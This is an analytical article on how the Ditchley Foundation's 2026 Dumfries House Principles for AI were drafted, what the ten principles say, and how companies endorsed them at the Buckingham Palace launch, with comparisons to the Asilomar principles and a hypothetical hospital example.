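This was hardly surprising for a meeting of that size. If 30 people had each spoken for ten minutes, that would have taken five hours before any drafting began. Government officials usually negotiate a summit declaration beforehand, as they did with the Bletchley Declaration. Ditchley could have tried the same thing by circulating a draft over the summer and asking the guests to approve it in front of the King.

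Asking the guests to endorse a prepared text would have given the King a result to announce in September. But some of them had done little to shape the wording, and their industry had split in public days earlier over how fast to go. Ditchley started with an open question instead, which gave the companies a chance to influence the text and gave Ditchley time to find wording they could accept. It also meant that the guests could take credit for attending without any obligation to continue.

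Enough of the guests continued the talks for Ditchley to produce a text. The reports from 17 September do not mention a plan for further talks, so it is unclear whether the guests agreed to them at the meeting or Ditchley arranged them afterwards.

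## How the text was drafted in confidence

Seventy-eight days passed between the September meeting and the publication of the Principles on 4 December. Very little about that period is public. The Ditchley Foundation covers it in a single sentence, writing that the Principles "evolved through further confidential discussions" that it had facilitated since September. It does not give the number or dates of these discussions, or mention whether people met in person.

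The start date is slightly uncertain. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that negotiations began "two months ago", which would mean early October. Ditchley's September date is probably the better one, since Ditchley ran the talks, and LaCasse may have been rounding. Both could also be right, if people began talking in September and started arguing over wording in October.

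AI companies were negotiating elsewhere at the same time. In September, major developers agreed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the Trump administration. LaCasse reports that by early December a White House task force had set deadlines for parts of it. Developers had until 31 December to launch internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation, and until the end of January to set up internal controls and independent compliance committees. Some companies presumably took part in both sets of talks. Any that did had good reason to check that the British text added nothing to their promises in Washington, though there is no public evidence that any company did so.

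Anthropic and OpenAI also published statements on AI regulation in the days before the launch. These set out what the two companies wanted from governments that week, but what they had asked Ditchley to include or leave out is not public.

### Who wrote it

Ditchley's word "evolved" leaves open who wrote the text. Constantin reports that Ditchley developed it in confidential talks with participants, and LaCasse goes further, writing that Ditchley "drafted the framework". Reuters gives the companies a larger role. Its early report, *King Charles unveiling 'human-centered' AI principles with tech giants* (2026), describes a framework "developed with" Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, in discussions that Ditchley "helped facilitate". Reuters kept both phrases in the later version that The Straits Times carried. D'Cruz, writing for The King's Foundation, credits Ditchley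 only with publishing the Principles, and thanks those who attended the summit and contributed to their development.

These accounts are probably not independent. Constantin and LaCasse both link to Ditchley's announcement, Reuters cites Ditchley, and none of them quotes a participant on who wrote what. So where Ditchley wrote "facilitated" and LaCasse wrote "drafted", LaCasse was more likely paraphrasing than reporting new information. LaCasse also mentions a "signing" of the Principles, which Ditchley does not, and this is another reason not to rely heavily on the article's choice of verbs.

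Ditchley probably kept the working text and revised it as participants commented. It ran the talks and published the result, and a large group of organisations can hardly produce a short document unless someone keeps the master copy. Ditchley says that participants from the companies and elsewhere "contributed to the development" of the Principles, so its staff did not do all the work themselves. Constantin's account fits this reading best, and Reuters' "developed with" is compatible with it.

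The idea that Ditchley did the drafting is an inference, and an academic or a company's policy team could have supplied the first draft. The evidence doesn't support the claim that the companies wrote the Principles, or the claim that Ditchley wrote them and presented the companies with a finished text.

Knowing who drafted the text would also reveal less about who shaped it than one might expect. Whoever writes the first draft has real influence, because everyone else then argues about that draft. But Ditchley needed a text that the companies could accept, and any of them could walk away. If Nvidia, for example, had made it clear in October that it would not support a principle about slowing AI development, a sensible drafter would have left that principle out of the next version, and Nvidia would have shaped the text without writing any of it.

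### What the participants disagreed about

At the Buckingham Palace reception, the King thanked the participants for their engagement despite "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", according to LaCasse. He said there had been "a remarkable willingness to listen" throughout, which he thought important even if it did not sound "particularly revolutionary".

The King's remark is the best public evidence that people argued over the text. A host has little reason to invent disagreements at a celebration, although the remark was also flattering, since a text that has come through robust debate sounds stronger than one everybody accepted at once. The King did not say what the participants disagreed about or how they resolved it. It is also unclear whether he sat in on any of the talks after September or relied on what Ditchley told him.

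One likely subject is whether companies should treat safety as a shared task, since Huang and Friar had emphasised different answers in September. The Ditchley Foundation may have hinted at another by saying that the Principles cannot resolve every important philosophical and ethical question. Its examples are the "ultimate form" of AI and what it would mean for humans to no longer be the only source of advanced intelligence.

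Hassabis, a leading figure in the process, has a firm view on the first of these questions, which Ditchley says the text cannot settle. He said in December that people should build AI as a tool for science and progress, and not as a "fully autonomous, or conscious entity" to which they might lose control. Other participants may have objected to his position, or they may equally have thought that a page or two of principles was the wrong place for it.

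### What remains unpublished

Ditchley has published the final text and named the employers of some contributors. It has not published:

- any earlier draft
- the names of the people who did the drafting
- the points in dispute
- the rule, if there was one, for deciding that the participants had agreed on a principle

The missing rule is probably the most important of these, because it affects what the finished text shows about the participants' views. If Ditchley required unanimity, every participant accepted all ten principles and could have blocked any of them. If it treated silence as consent, some participants may have disliked a principle but not thought it worth contesting. If Ditchley's director judged for himself when there was enough support, a participant may have openly opposed something now in the text.

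Comparing earlier drafts with the final version would show whether the talks had made the commitments firmer or weaker, for example by changing a "must" to a "should". The final text alone can't show this, because a cautious sentence may be a compromise that took weeks to reach, or it may have been in the first draft and attracted no comment.

It is also unclear who was in the group. D'Cruz's thanks could suggest that those who attended in September were the same people who developed the text, but Ditchley does not say so. A company that joined in November would have had much less chance to influence the text than one involved from the beginning.

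### Was confidentiality justified?

The main argument for drafting in private is that it is easier for participants to change their minds. Huang had criticised the call for a slowdown. If the negotiation had been open, newspapers would have reported his acceptance of a principle about caution as a climbdown, and he might have refused it for that reason alone. In private he could accept it, or suggest wording he preferred, without explaining himself to anyone outside.

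This argument has limits when the participants are competitors. Confidentiality kept OpenAI's comments from the press but not from Google DeepMind. A company would still have been careful about describing its unreleased models or the weaknesses in its safeguards, so the talks were probably franker about values and wording than about the technology.

Because the drafting was confidential, outsiders can't see what the participants removed, or who had the influence to remove it. For example, in July Hassabis had called for a global standards organisation for AI, based in the United States, and The Next Web thought that an informal gathering like the one at Dumfries House was the place to test such an idea. The Principles do not set out a regulatory system. Hassabis may never have raised his proposal in the talks, other companies may have opposed it, or Ditchley may have ruled the subject out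 before anyone discussed it. Outsiders would judge the companies' part in the process quite differently in each case, but they can't tell which happened. The Next Web similarly noted that whether the September meeting was convening or lobbying would depend on what people said there.

Private drafting also excludes anyone without an invitation. D'Cruz writes that the Principles recognise the importance of drawing on the "wealth of knowledge that already exists across communities and cultures". Ditchley says that people from civil society contributed, but outsiders such as the campaigners on Prestwick beach had no public draft to comment on. Ditchley could have published one in October and taken comments for a month. That would have taken much of the eleven weeks and might have pushed the companies to go back to defending their public positions. It would also have brought in objections from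 people who have to live beside the data centres.

On balance, Ditchley had a good case for confidentiality during the talks and a weaker one after they ended. By 4 December nobody needed privacy to change position on the wording. Ditchley still had to protect the anonymity of people who had spoken on that understanding, but this is a reason to withhold names, not the subjects of disagreement. Its ordinary conference reports describe disagreements without attributing them.

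Anonymity would admittedly be harder to preserve here. Nvidia is the best-known chip designer among the companies Ditchley named, so a report that "a chip company" had opposed a principle would identify it to most readers. Ditchley could still explain, without exposing anyone, how it decided that a principle was agreed. As of 5 December, it had published the text only a day earlier, so a fuller account may still follow.

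### How the Asilomar principles were agreed

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was much more open about its method when it brought researchers and industry figures to Asilomar in 2017. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the group arrived at its list of principles.

The organisers began by reading reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiling a long list of opinions on how to manage them. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees for improvements and additions, then revised the draft significantly. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new version, proposed several more principles and improved some of the existing ones. In several cases they produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers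 then surveyed all the attendees on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

An outsider can learn several things from this that are unknown about the Dumfries House text. The organisers wrote the first draft, so they had the most influence over which subjects came up. The attendees had at least two chances to change the draft, and did change it. Each principle had very broad support, though up to one participant in ten could have withheld support from any of them.

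The organisers' account gives the threshold but not the level of support for each principle, so readers can't tell which ones everyone supported and which only just passed. It also omits the rejected versions, so readers wouldn't know if a much stricter principle had been dropped with 85% support. A high threshold tends to favour wording that people can interpret in different ways.

One of the 23 principles states that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's future capabilities. Dan Weld and Roman Yampolskiy, two researchers who signed the principles, both supported this one. Weld agreed as a scientist who dislikes unjustified assumptions, but said that it "bothers me" because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorism. Yampolskiy thought that people should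 assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. A count of supporters would include both men, although Weld feared that the principle would distract people with the danger that Yampolskiy wanted them to prepare for.

Readers know about this difference because the organisers published the researchers' comments. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists interviews with fifteen researchers and invites the public to a moderated debate about the principles. These interviews are arguably more informative than the 90% figure because they show what people thought they were agreeing to.

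The survey also covered only people the organisers chose. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes its conferences as "invite-only", and some guests had close ties to the host. All three co-founders of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk spoke or sat on panels, according to CSER (2017), and one, Jaan Tallinn, had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Critics outside the conference soon found gaps. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, argued that the two principles on transparency were "much too narrow" because they covered only harm caused by AI and its use in judicial decisions. He thought many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to perceive.

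Ditchley could not simply have copied the Asilomar threshold of 90% support. Among the about 30 people reported at the September meeting, that would mean 27 in favour and three against. Three dissenters make little difference at a conference of researchers, but if these three had come from Nvidia, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the principle would have lost much of its value. For talks among companies, it would be more useful to know which of them accepted each principle and how they understood it. Ditchley could have asked each company for a short public statement on both points at the end of the talks, while keeping the earlier arguments private.

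## What the ten principles say

The Principles consist of ten one-sentence headlines, each followed by "practical implications". Thesis9 and *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, list the same ten headlines in the same order. The press covers the implications in less detail, and most of that coverage comes from a Politico article that Thesis9 summarises. A term that looks undefined in a headline may therefore be explained more fully further down in Ditchley's document.

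### The ten headlines

1. *AI is an essential engine of human progress.* This is a claim about the world, so nobody can comply with it or breach it. But anyone who accepts it also accepts that going without AI, or waiting for it, has a cost. "Progress" could mean longer lives, higher incomes or new knowledge, and these don't always arrive together.

2. *Prudence at the frontier is common sense.* This presumably applies to the companies that build the most capable models. The headline leaves open how careful they should be, and whether prudence could ever mean stopping. The Associated Press report on ABC News adds that developers must address the technology's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", which are risks to humanity's survival. Unintended consequences are closer to the loss of control that the King feared in September than to deliberate misuse.

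3. *AI must serve human beings and the environment.* It is fairly clear what serving people would involve, but much less clear for the environment. An AI system that discovers drugs in a data centre powered by gas helps people and does some environmental harm. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, takes the Principles to mean that AI should develop in a way that "does not damage the environment". Read literally, that would rule out almost every data centre.

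4. *Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable.* Constantin takes this to mean power over AI, which would cover the companies that own the largest models and perhaps the governments that use them. The headline doesn't identify who should hold them to account. Courts, voters, customers and shareholders are all candidates. A company whose board can dismiss its chief executive could argue that it already complies.

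5. *Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate.* If a decision matters enough, some person has to answer for it and can't simply blame the machine. "Ultimate" suggests life and death, or even the survival of humanity, but the practical implications seem to set a lower threshold.

6. *The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital.* This describes the scope of the other nine. It presumably brings in driverless cars, robots and drones, and it may also bring in the buildings and power lines that AI needs. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles*, an article by a company news desk working from other reports, folded this one into the fifth and ended up with a list of nine.

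7. *AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design.* This is mainly a request to developers, who would have to build in these qualities from the start instead of adding them after complaints. KBY Technologies objects that almost any product could pass, because nobody has defined the test. That goes a little too far, since a chatbot that told its users it was human would fail on any reading of "honest". But the objection works well against "transparent", which could mean telling people that they are talking to a machine, publishing the training data or letting outsiders inspect the model. The first costs a company almost nothing, and the others could cost it a great deal.

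8. *The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly.* People disagree about what "fairly" means. It could require equal shares, larger shares for those in greater need, or compensation for those who carry the burdens. A town next to a new data centre might reasonably ask for cheaper electricity under the last of these and get nothing under the first.

9. *AI can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work*, of a kind that adds to people's dignity. Employers would have to do much of this, along with the developers who decide which tasks to automate. The headline concerns the quality of work and gives no assurance about the number of jobs. An employer that replaced a thousand dull jobs with fifty interesting ones could claim to have followed it.

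10. *AI can and should expand the benefits of education*, in particular for young and disadvantaged people. Constantin paraphrases this as wider access to education, which is easier to achieve. A company can give every pupil in a poor district access to an AI tutor in an afternoon, but the pupils benefit only if they learn something from it. The headline doesn't settle who should pay for the tutor or check the results.

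None of the ten headlines names a person or organisation that has to act. Their grammatical subject is usually AI or an abstraction such as power or prudence. The Ditchley Foundation writes about values and limits against which "we might judge our choices". Constantin takes "we" to mean companies and governments, but the word could equally include a head teacher choosing software for a school.

This makes the list widely applicable, but it also makes it hard to say who is responsible when a principle is not met. Suppose AI leaves a region with fewer good jobs, contrary to the ninth principle. The developer could blame the employers who used its product to cut staff, the employers could blame competition, and both could blame the government for not retraining people.

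LaCasse describes the seventh principle as something developers "will" do. This changes a recommendation about AI into a promise by companies, which is a bigger change than the one in the headline.

### The practical implications

Thesis9 reports three practical implications, and they are more specific than the headlines.

The first is a route of appeal to a human being, under the fifth principle, for anyone affected by a highly consequential decision involving AI in areas including health, justice, education and security. The inclusion of education suggests that "ultimate" is meant broadly, because few people would call the stakes ultimate when a university rejects an applicant, though the decision is important. AI also only has to be "involved", so a prisoner should apparently have a route of appeal even if a judge made the decision after reading an AI system's estimate of whether the prisoner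 would reoffend.

An appeal is most useful when somebody can reverse the decision. A student can take up a place a few weeks late, and a court can release a prisoner, although it can't give back the time. In security, the decision may be whether to fire a weapon, and a human would have to step in beforehand because the person most affected may not survive to appeal. An appeal also depends on people knowing that AI played a part, so this implication would achieve little without the transparency in the seventh principle.

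The second implication is that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. This is probably the clearest of the three about whom it protects, but "manipulation" is hard to define. Most people would say a chatbot is manipulating a lonely child if it tells her it will be sad if she logs off, but it is harder to say whether one that keeps her talking for just as long by being good company is doing so. Companies also can't give someone special protection without some idea of who that person is. To protect children, they would need to estimate users' ages, which usually means collecting more information about everybody.

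The third concerns data centres. Thesis9 reports that the document acknowledges the growing local backlash against them and warns that infrastructure may not be sustainable, environmentally or politically, if companies build it without community engagement or damage the environment. The campaigners on Prestwick beach and the marchers in Edinburgh could take some encouragement from seeing their complaint taken seriously in a text that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon helped to develop.

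But the warning is mostly about what may happen to the projects. On Thesis9's account, a company that ignores the neighbours takes a risk, but the neighbours are not said to have a right to refuse. "Engagement" is also a modest demand, since a developer could hold public meetings in Irvine, listen to objections, and then build the data centre exactly as planned. Lauchlin, the campaigner from West Kilbride, wanted a moratorium, which this implication does not call for.

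### Accountability and control

News organisations described the fifth principle in noticeably different ways:

| Source | How it describes the principle |
|---|---|
| Headline in the Principles | Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate |
| Reuters, in The Straits Times | Humans keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences |
| Constantin | Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest |
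| Associated Press, on ABC News | Humans must always be in control of AI because the "stakes are ultimate" |
| LaCasse | Humans will always remain in control of AI systems |

Reuters and Constantin stay close to the original. The other two describe a different and much more demanding principle.

Being accountable for a decision means having to explain it, correct it if it was wrong and accept the consequences. Controlling a system means being able to direct or stop it. People often have one without the other. If a dog slips its lead and bites a stranger, the owner is accountable despite having lost control of the dog. A technician who can switch off a computer system controls it, but may never have to explain why it stayed on.

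The Associated Press also changed "where" to "because". The headline is about cases where the stakes are ultimate, which implies that in many other cases they are not. In the Associated Press version, the stakes are ultimate for AI as a whole, so humans must always be in control of all of it.

This could have an innocent explanation. In Ditchley's announcement, OpenAI's George Osborne said that developers must ensure "people are always in control", and Hassabis spoke at the launch about the danger of ceding control to AI. A reporter could easily have merged these remarks with the fifth principle. The practical implications may also include something about control that other outlets did not mention. But Osborne and Hassabis were giving their own views, and the headline itself is weaker than what either of them said.

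The difference could matter a good deal in practice. An electricity company might let an AI system disconnect parts of the grid during a cyberattack, faster than any engineer can follow, and name a director who will answer for whatever the system does. That arrangement seems to satisfy the fifth principle as written, but it would not satisfy the Associated Press version, because nobody could stop the system in time.

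Accountability and control are easy to confuse, as KBY Technologies' guidance for small businesses shows. It advises them to write down who is responsible when an AI tool gets something wrong, which is good advice about accountability. It also advises them to have someone check before an AI tool sends money or deletes files, and presents this as the accountability principle in practice, though it is a form of control.

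Accountability is arguably worth little without some control. Blaming a director for something nobody could have prevented is unfair and does little to prevent the next accident. Lazar's comments at the launch lend some support to this view. He wanted clarity about who is accountable at every stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, together with testing, monitoring and the ability to intervene when things go wrong. Intervening is a form of control. But he was describing what engineers need to do to put the Principles into practice, and the headline alone would not oblige anyone to do it.

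Accountability is least useful against the danger that worried the King in September, an AI system escaping human control completely. Identifying the people responsible would not restore control. The second principle is more relevant, because a prudent company might decide not to build such a system.

### Where the principles conflict

The first two principles can conflict over when a company should release a model. Suppose a new model would speed up research into cancer drugs, but the company's tests have not ruled out that it could also help someone make a biological weapon. The first principle is a reason to release it, since patients may die while the company runs more tests, but the second is a reason to wait. Neither helps the company decide how much evidence of safety is enough. Huang and Amodei could therefore accept both principles and still disagree about a slowdown.

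Two people at the launch came closer to saying which should take priority when progress and prudence conflict. Osborne said that safety should set "the pace of progress", and Hassabis told the audience that "we need to give ourselves the time and space to get the science right". Either idea would make the list considerably more demanding if it were one of the ten headlines. As the list stands, a company can agree that AI drives progress and that prudence is sensible without accepting that prudence should ever slow progress.

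The King was more optimistic. According to The Straits Times, he said the Principles reflect an understanding that progress and human values "are not opposing forces" and can develop in harmony. He may well be right over several decades, because people are unlikely to keep using a technology they don't trust. But the prospect of long-term harmony doesn't help a company decide whether to release its model in March or September.

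Other conflicts are less obvious. Giving free AI tutors to millions of disadvantaged children would fit the tenth principle closely, but it would require a lot of computing power and therefore more data centres, which is hard to reconcile with serving the environment. The eighth principle also complicates this, because the children who benefit would mostly live far from the towns burdened by the data centres.

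Within the seventh principle, transparency can conflict with safety. If a developer publishes exactly how its safeguards work, outside researchers can check them, but criminals can also look for weaknesses, which would reduce safety, at least for a while.

Only the third and fifth principles use "must", while five others use "should". There is no evidence that the drafters intended this difference to set an order of priority. If it did, serving people and the environment and keeping humans accountable would come first, and prudence would fall near the bottom, since the second headline contains neither word.

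Most codes of ethics have conflicts like these, which are hard to avoid in a short list. Ditchley wants the Principles to help people "ask the right questions" when AI presents them with new dilemmas, and an unranked list can do that. But without a ranking, a company can defend almost any decision by citing whichever principle favours it.

### Regulation and AI's ultimate form

Ditchley says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, which is a narrower position than opposing regulation. Neither a company lobbying against an AI law nor a minister proposing one can fairly cite the Principles in support. According to KBY Technologies, the Royal Academy of Engineering takes a similar view, that the Principles are meant to complement existing work by companies, universities, civil society and governments rather than replace it.

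Hassabis saw this restraint as a strength. He said the initiative "looks beyond regulation" to deeper questions about people's values and their relationship with technology. These questions are important, and a law could not settle all of them, but it would make some of the practical implications much more reliable. For example, a law could require a hospital to listen when a patient wants to appeal to a human, whereas the hospital can ignore a principle.

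Ditchley also leaves AI's "ultimate form" open, which is sensible, since the participants could have debated it at length. But the wording is not completely neutral, because two ideas in the text make more sense if AI remains a tool. The third principle is that AI must serve human beings, and Ditchley describes the whole text as resting on the idea that humanity should be "the author of the human story".

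The ten headlines contain nothing about the interests of AI systems. If people one day had good reason to think that an AI system was conscious and could suffer, they might ask whether it should have to serve anyone. Hassabis would avoid the problem by not building such a system, but the Principles don't rule out building one. Thesis9 reports that the King acknowledged the text could never be the final word on such a fast-moving subject. The lack of anything on AI systems' interests is one of the likelier reasons it would need revision.

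### An illustration: ranking patients in a hospital

A hypothetical hospital has 200 patients waiting for heart surgery and can operate on ten a week. It buys an AI system that reads the patients' records and ranks all 200, and a surgeon approves the list every Monday.

The fifth principle applies because the practical implications mention health and some patients may die while they wait. Somebody must therefore answer for the ranking, but the headline doesn't specify who. It could be the surgeon who approves it, the managers who bought the system or the company that built it. Lazar's approach would make the company responsible for the system's design and the hospital responsible for its use.

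Naming the surgeon makes her accountable for the ranking but doesn't guarantee her much control over it. If she has ten minutes to approve the list, she can spend only three seconds on each patient.

The patients should also be able to appeal to a human. If the woman in 140th place, who faces a 14-week wait, appeals and a doctor moves her up to 20th, the 120 people she passes each drop one place without a hearing, and twelve of them wait a week longer. An appeal works well when a decision affects one person, but a ranking affects everyone on the list, which the reported implication doesn't address.

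Under the seventh principle, the hospital should test the system on its own patients before relying on it, and tell them that AI helped to rank them. Otherwise they wouldn't know they had anything to appeal against. The principle is harder to apply if the hospital can choose between a system that predicts deaths more accurately and one whose reasoning a doctor can follow. The first is arguably safer and the second is more transparent, but under the principle a system should be both.

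The fourth principle is relevant if the supplier refuses to explain the ranking because its method is a trade secret. The supplier would then have considerable power over the patients without having to justify how it used that power. The principle counts against this, but it doesn't specify whether the supplier should explain itself to the hospital, a regulator or the patients.

The hospital would need the most help with fairness. One of its patients, a 45-year-old, would gain about twenty years of life from the operation and can safely wait for months. Another, an 80-year-old, would gain about three years but will probably die within a month without it. If the system ranks patients by the years they stand to gain, the younger one goes first, even though she could have waited. If it ranks them by urgency, the older one goes first. If it ranks them by time on the waiting list, whoever joined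 earlier goes first. Each ranking reflects a recognisable idea of fairness, so the hospital could choose any of them and claim to be following the eighth principle.

The third principle doesn't settle it either, because a system that saved more lives overall would serve human beings in one sense but could still leave some patients worse off than under the old list.

The first principle would count against delay if the new ranking saved lives. The second may not offset this, because its headline covers prudence only at the frontier, and a system that ranks patients could be fairly simple software, far less capable than the most advanced AI of its time. The hospital would still have good reason to be careful before trusting such a system with 200 lives.

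## The launch at Buckingham Palace and who endorsed the principles

Ditchley published the Principles on Friday 4 December 2026, and the King marked the occasion with a reception at Buckingham Palace. Geo News' *King Charles, Andy Burnham integrate AI with Buckingham Palace* (2026) went online shortly before 3 p.m. London time and describes a picture of the King walking with Prime Minister Andy Burnham and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, so the reception had started by then.

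Burnham and Hassabis are the only palace guests whom both Reuters and Geo News name. The Associated Press report on ABC News said representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were "on hand". The Ditchley Foundation also listed participants from Microsoft and Amazon, but neither account names the individuals.

George Osborne of OpenAI, Sir John Lazar of the Royal Academy of Engineering and Sir Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, were all quoted that day and may well have attended the launch, but the quotes don't confirm it. Osborne's and Lazar's comments appeared in Ditchley's written announcement, and the Associated Press quoted Berners-Lee without mentioning where he was.

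### The King's speech

In September the King had asked the executives for reassurance that people would not lose control of their destiny. He sounded more certain in December, when, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said that "the decisions will remain ours; the consequences will remain ours," and that the future would too.

As a forecast, this is hard to reconcile with what his guests had been saying. Four days earlier Burnham had warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". Hassabis spoke of the risk of ceding control to AI. If they are right, developers and governments will have to act for the decisions to remain ours.

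The King's words make more sense as a statement about responsibility. He introduced them by saying that the Principles place "obligations on all of us", so he probably meant that people can't blame a machine for a choice they allowed it to make. This is close to the fifth principle, on accountability. But "all of us" includes people like a nurse in Cumnock, who has almost no say in how OpenAI trains its next model. As in September, the King avoided telling any particular company what it should do.

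According to LaCasse, he also said he wanted society to benefit from AI's power while ensuring that "humanity, as part of nature, remains sacred". The reference to nature reflects his philosophy of harmony, but "sacred" is new and sets a stricter standard than anything in the ten headlines. People don't usually weigh something sacred against faster economic growth, whereas a company could accept all ten principles and still risk some harm to people in return for a large benefit.

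The King hoped that the relationships and conversations behind the text would continue, to ensure the "more rapid and practical implementation of these principles", since there was "little time to lose". So he regarded publication as an early and rather slow step. In the passages that reporters quoted, he gave no date and did not suggest who should implement the principles. Both omissions fit his constitutional position, but others will have to decide the timing and who is responsible.

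### The prime minister's presence

Burnham, the head of the government, attended the launch, though the government had not organised it. The reports quote his warnings from earlier in the week but nothing he said about the Principles, so his view of them is unclear.

Britain was due to take over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, the following month. The Associated Press reported that Burnham wanted to use the presidency to work out a global agreement on AI, which world leaders would ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester. That agreement would be between governments, and China is a G20 member, so it could reach countries whose companies may have had no part in Ditchley's talks.

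The Principles might help Burnham a little, because a company that has publicly accepted "prudence at the frontier" will find it more embarrassing to lobby against an agreement that calls for prudence. But there is no public evidence that he intends to use them this way.

LaCasse's headline credits the "UK" with securing safety pledges from the companies, which overstates the government's role. The word "pledges" is also doubtful, because its accuracy depends on what the companies did.

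### Attending, contributing, welcoming and signing

If an AI company built a data centre in 2028 despite its neighbours' objections, and a campaigner accused it of ignoring the Principles, its best reply would depend on how it was involved with the Principles in 2026.

If someone from the company only attended the reception, the company can reply that accepting an invitation from the King is good manners. If an employee contributed to the text, the company can say that other people decided which of the employee's ideas to keep. If the company publicly welcomed the Principles, the campaigner can quote its statement, although the company may answer that it welcomed them as part of a debate. A company that signed the Principles is the most constrained, because it has to argue that the data centre complies or explain why it has changed its mind.

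News reports often treat contributing to the Principles as agreeing to them. *The New Statesman* in Ghana reported that tech leaders "agree to" the Principles, and a later headline called them rules "agreed with" Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. It is reasonable to guess that the companies agreed, because one that strongly objected could have left the talks and kept its name out of the announcement. But Ditchley has not explained how it decided that participants had agreed on a principle, so contributing to the text is weak evidence of supporting all ten.

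Ditchley's wording leaves it unclear whether all the guests from outside the companies had worked on the principles. It wrote that the reception would bring together contributors, "including participants from" the six companies, "as well as leading voices" from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy. Constantin takes the second group to be contributors too. This is probably right, since the Associated Press also reported that people from government and academia took part in the confidential talks. But the sentence could equally mean that some of these leading voices attended without having worked on the text.

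The phrase "participants from" a company also leaves open whether those people represented it. At its ordinary conferences, Ditchley treats guests as speaking for themselves, not their employers. If it kept that convention here, an Amazon employee could have helped write the ninth principle, on fulfilling work, without Amazon taking a position on it.

### Did the companies sign?

The claim that companies signed the Principles comes from LaCasse's article for IAPP. LaCasse gives Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as examples of "signatories", crediting this to the BBC, and refers twice to the "signing" of the Principles.

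This deserves some weight because the BBC covers the palace closely and could have learned something that Ditchley left out of its announcement. But LaCasse is paraphrasing the BBC, so "signatories" may be LaCasse's word. In a picture caption in the same article, the developers "sign on" to the Principles, which in everyday English can just mean agreeing with them.

The evidence that the companies did not sign the Principles is better. Ditchley's announcement doesn't list signatories or mention a signing. A signature from Nvidia or OpenAI would have been major news for Ditchley, which had no obvious reason to hide it. Osborne only welcomed the Principles, and an executive whose company had just signed them would probably have said so. Reuters reported no signatures either.

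Faisal (2026) writes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the Principles "carry no list of signatories". This is weak supporting evidence, because the article appeared on a small technology news site and Faisal may only have noticed that Ditchley's announcement had no list.

So the companies probably did not sign anything. Signatures on the document itself would disprove this, and a statement from one of the five that it had signed would be strong evidence against it.

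LaCasse also calls the "binding nature" of the Principles unclear, but they are voluntary, as Faisal says. Signatures would have made it clearer who had promised to follow the Principles, but would not have turned them into law.

Ditchley could have asked the companies to sign at the palace, which would have given their lawyers and boards a reason to read the text closely beforehand. But if five of the six had signed, the next day's headlines would have been about the sixth, and Ditchley would have been under pressure to soften whichever principle that company disliked. A signing ceremony would also have been awkward for the King, because it could have looked like an agreement between the Crown and a group of American companies.

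The loss is also smaller than it may seem, because none of the ten headlines contains a specific task for anyone. The nineteen scientists who signed the 2023 statement from Ditchley Park made demands that people could check, such as spending a third of AI research budgets on safety. A company that signed "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" would have promised very little, and the main effect would have been that critics could quote the sentence against it.

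### Who welcomed the Principles

OpenAI gave the clearest endorsement of any company. Osborne, a former British chancellor of the exchequer, said "We welcome" the Principles but "I thank His Majesty", which suggests that he was welcoming them on the company's behalf. He also said that those building AI have a responsibility to let safety determine the pace.

In his December statement, Osborne endorsed the text and accepted responsibility in general terms, but he didn't promise to do anything differently. As Stan reported, the executives had made no public commitment in September to change anything either. Like Friar, Osborne presumably doesn't decide when the company trains or releases a model.

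Hassabis was warmer about the Principles, calling them an "important initiative" and, according to Reuters, an important contribution to the global debate. He valued the questions they raised about how people "work together internationally" to realise AI's benefits. He was also more worried about the technology. In remarks published by the Associated Press, he said that the time available to get the science right was "only getting shorter" and that safety and security research needed "an order of magnitude more resources and talent".

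That last remark was probably the most concrete thing anyone said at the launch. An order of magnitude is about ten times, so a company that spent 3% of its research budget on safety would have to spend about 30%, close to the third that the scientists had asked for in 2023. But Hassabis was talking about the field as a whole, and the reports include no promise about Google DeepMind's own budget. None of the ten headlines is a call for more safety research.

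It is also slightly unclear how far he was speaking for his company. Reuters and LaCasse call him its founder and chairman, while Geo News calls him its chief executive. The first title is more likely to be current, since the September reports also call him chair. A chair's praise is good evidence that Google DeepMind supports the Principles, but weaker evidence that its managers have agreed to apply them. It is weaker still as evidence about Google, the parent company, which LaCasse lists as a signatory instead of Google DeepMind.

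Among endorsers outside the companies, Lazar called the Principles "a welcome contribution" to ensuring that AI serves people and society. He added that it was "on us", apparently meaning engineers, to turn them into responsible practice, and gave some advice on how to do so. This is closer to accepting a task than anything in Osborne's statement. The Academy had also published a guide to sustainable AI adoption that week, so Lazar could point to work already under way. Ditchley does not say whether the Academy took part in the talks.

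D'Cruz wrote on behalf of The King's Foundation that it "welcomes the publication" of the Principles. The Foundation is the King's own charity, so a cool response would have been very surprising. Its welcome therefore does not show whether the text persuaded anyone who was not already involved.

Berners-Lee's support is more informative because he has no AI model to sell on the scale of OpenAI's or Google's. He called the initiative "timely", according to the Associated Press, but one adjective is weak evidence, and he was presumably speaking for himself.

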